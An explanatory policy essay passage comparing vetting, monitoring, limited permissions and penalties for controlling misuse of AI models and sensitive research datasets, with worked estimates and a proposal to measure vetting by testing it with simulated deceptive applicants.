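Limited permissions reduce the harm that anyone who passes vetting can do. Anthropic's classifiers kept the bird flu researcher on two of its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help by the company's estimate. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need and designing security on the assumption that someone has already broken in. However, honest researchers also get weaker tools.

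Penalties take little effort to impose, but they work only on people who can be found and who have something to lose. NIH could suspend Pesta but not his collaborators, who had no access to lose. UK Biobank banned whole hospitals, which gives institutions a reason to supervise their staff but also punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong. Harsh penalties can also discourage researchers from reporting their own mistakes. NIH often imposed no penalty on those who did so and quickly corrected them, which probably helped it learn of more violations.

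These controls work best together. Suppose monitoring catches 70% of ill-intentioned users before they do harm. Without vetting, 3 of the 10 in the example would succeed. With vetting, only 2 would be admitted, and on average 0.6 would succeed. The real improvement is probably smaller, because someone skilled enough to deceive a screener may also know how to avoid attention afterwards.

If a developer could use only one of these controls, monitoring would usually be a better choice than vetting for a model on the developer's own servers. For data or model weights, a secure environment would be better than monitoring or vetting. Vetting matters more when a single answer could do serious harm.

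### The best case for vetting

Counts of refused applicants leave out people who never apply. Suppose 10 people with bad intentions consider applying, but 5 give up on learning that they must show a passport and name their employer. The check then catches 4 of the remaining 5. The developer would record only 4 refusals, although vetting had kept out 9 people. Nobody has measured this deterrent effect for AI models. The passport requirement will also put off some honest people, such as pseudonymous researchers.

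Vetting also makes misuse traceable. UK Biobank knew what data it had given to whom, so it could match the data in the listings to particular projects and question a named scientist at each hospital. Anthropic could not trace the operator of the chikungunya platform this way. After it banned the accounts in May, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

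Finally, vetting makes misuse slower and harder. The race researchers had to find a professor, coach him and wait for approval. In 2024, an unidentified researcher in China got the ABCD data only by faking an affiliation with an American university, according to McIntire. Both attempts succeeded, but they required deception that many people wouldn't attempt. Deception also leaves evidence, such as the emails about the "sneaky" application that later came out in court.

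The amount vetting adds to the cost of misuse depends on the easiest way around it. A reseller's account may cost a few dollars, and an approved colleague may lend a login for free. Reference checks and accreditations add little if people can avoid them this cheaply. This supports the view in *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) that vetting institutions and researchers "is not enough".

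### How developers could measure it

Testing a small program's vetting by waiting for misuse takes a long time. If an auditor examined 1,000 randomly chosen members and found no misuse, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which is three times the share of ill-intentioned applicants in the example. The auditor would need to examine about 10,000 members to lower that limit to 0.03%, and few programs for the riskiest models are likely to have that many.

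A developer could get results faster by testing its checks directly. It could hire people to apply with forged documents, shell companies, borrowed credentials and misleading proposals, then count how many it rejects. If it rejected 80 of 100, its true rejection rate for that kind of deception would probably be between about 71% and 87%. The testers would have to resemble real attackers, and the screeners couldn't know which applications were tests.

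A developer could combine this figure with the share of honest applicants it wrongly refuses, which an independent audit of refusals would reveal. It would still have to guess how many real applicants intend harm and how much damage they would do, but it could see whether requiring another document catches more impostors or only turns away more researchers.
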